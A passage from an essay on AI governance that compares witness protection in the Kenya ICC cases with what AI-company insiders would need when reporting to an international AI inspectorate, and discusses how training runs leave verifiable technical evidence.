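The publicly documented disputes between AI companies and their insiders concern jobs, money and contracts, and have not involved violence comparable to the threats, disappearances and killings reported around the Kenya cases. Most AI insiders also have better access to lawyers, journalists and new jobs than the Kenyan witnesses had. Someone who mainly fears losing equity needs different help from someone who fears being murdered. A programme designed to protect insiders from murder could waste money or scare off people who might otherwise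 speak.

AI development also leaves more evidence than a political meeting does. A large training run needs chips, electricity and staff, and produces technical records. Prosecutors in the Ruto case had to ask insiders what politicians had said in a private house more than five years earlier. An inspectorate that received a report during a training run might be able to confirm it within days.

An inspectorate will depend more on witnesses the more it has to prove what people intended, or the less it is allowed to see. The technical evidence may show how much computing a company used but not whether its managers knew they were breaking a rule. A government may also refuse access to a military site, leaving inspectors with satellite images and an insider's account.

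Kenya was also an extreme case because two of the accused won control of the state during the proceedings. An employee who reports a private company in a country with independent courts is in a much better position, and stronger employment law may be enough to protect them. But the line between company and state could blur if governments become more involved in decisions about AI. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. An insider who objected to an approved release would be questioning the government's decision as well as the company's.
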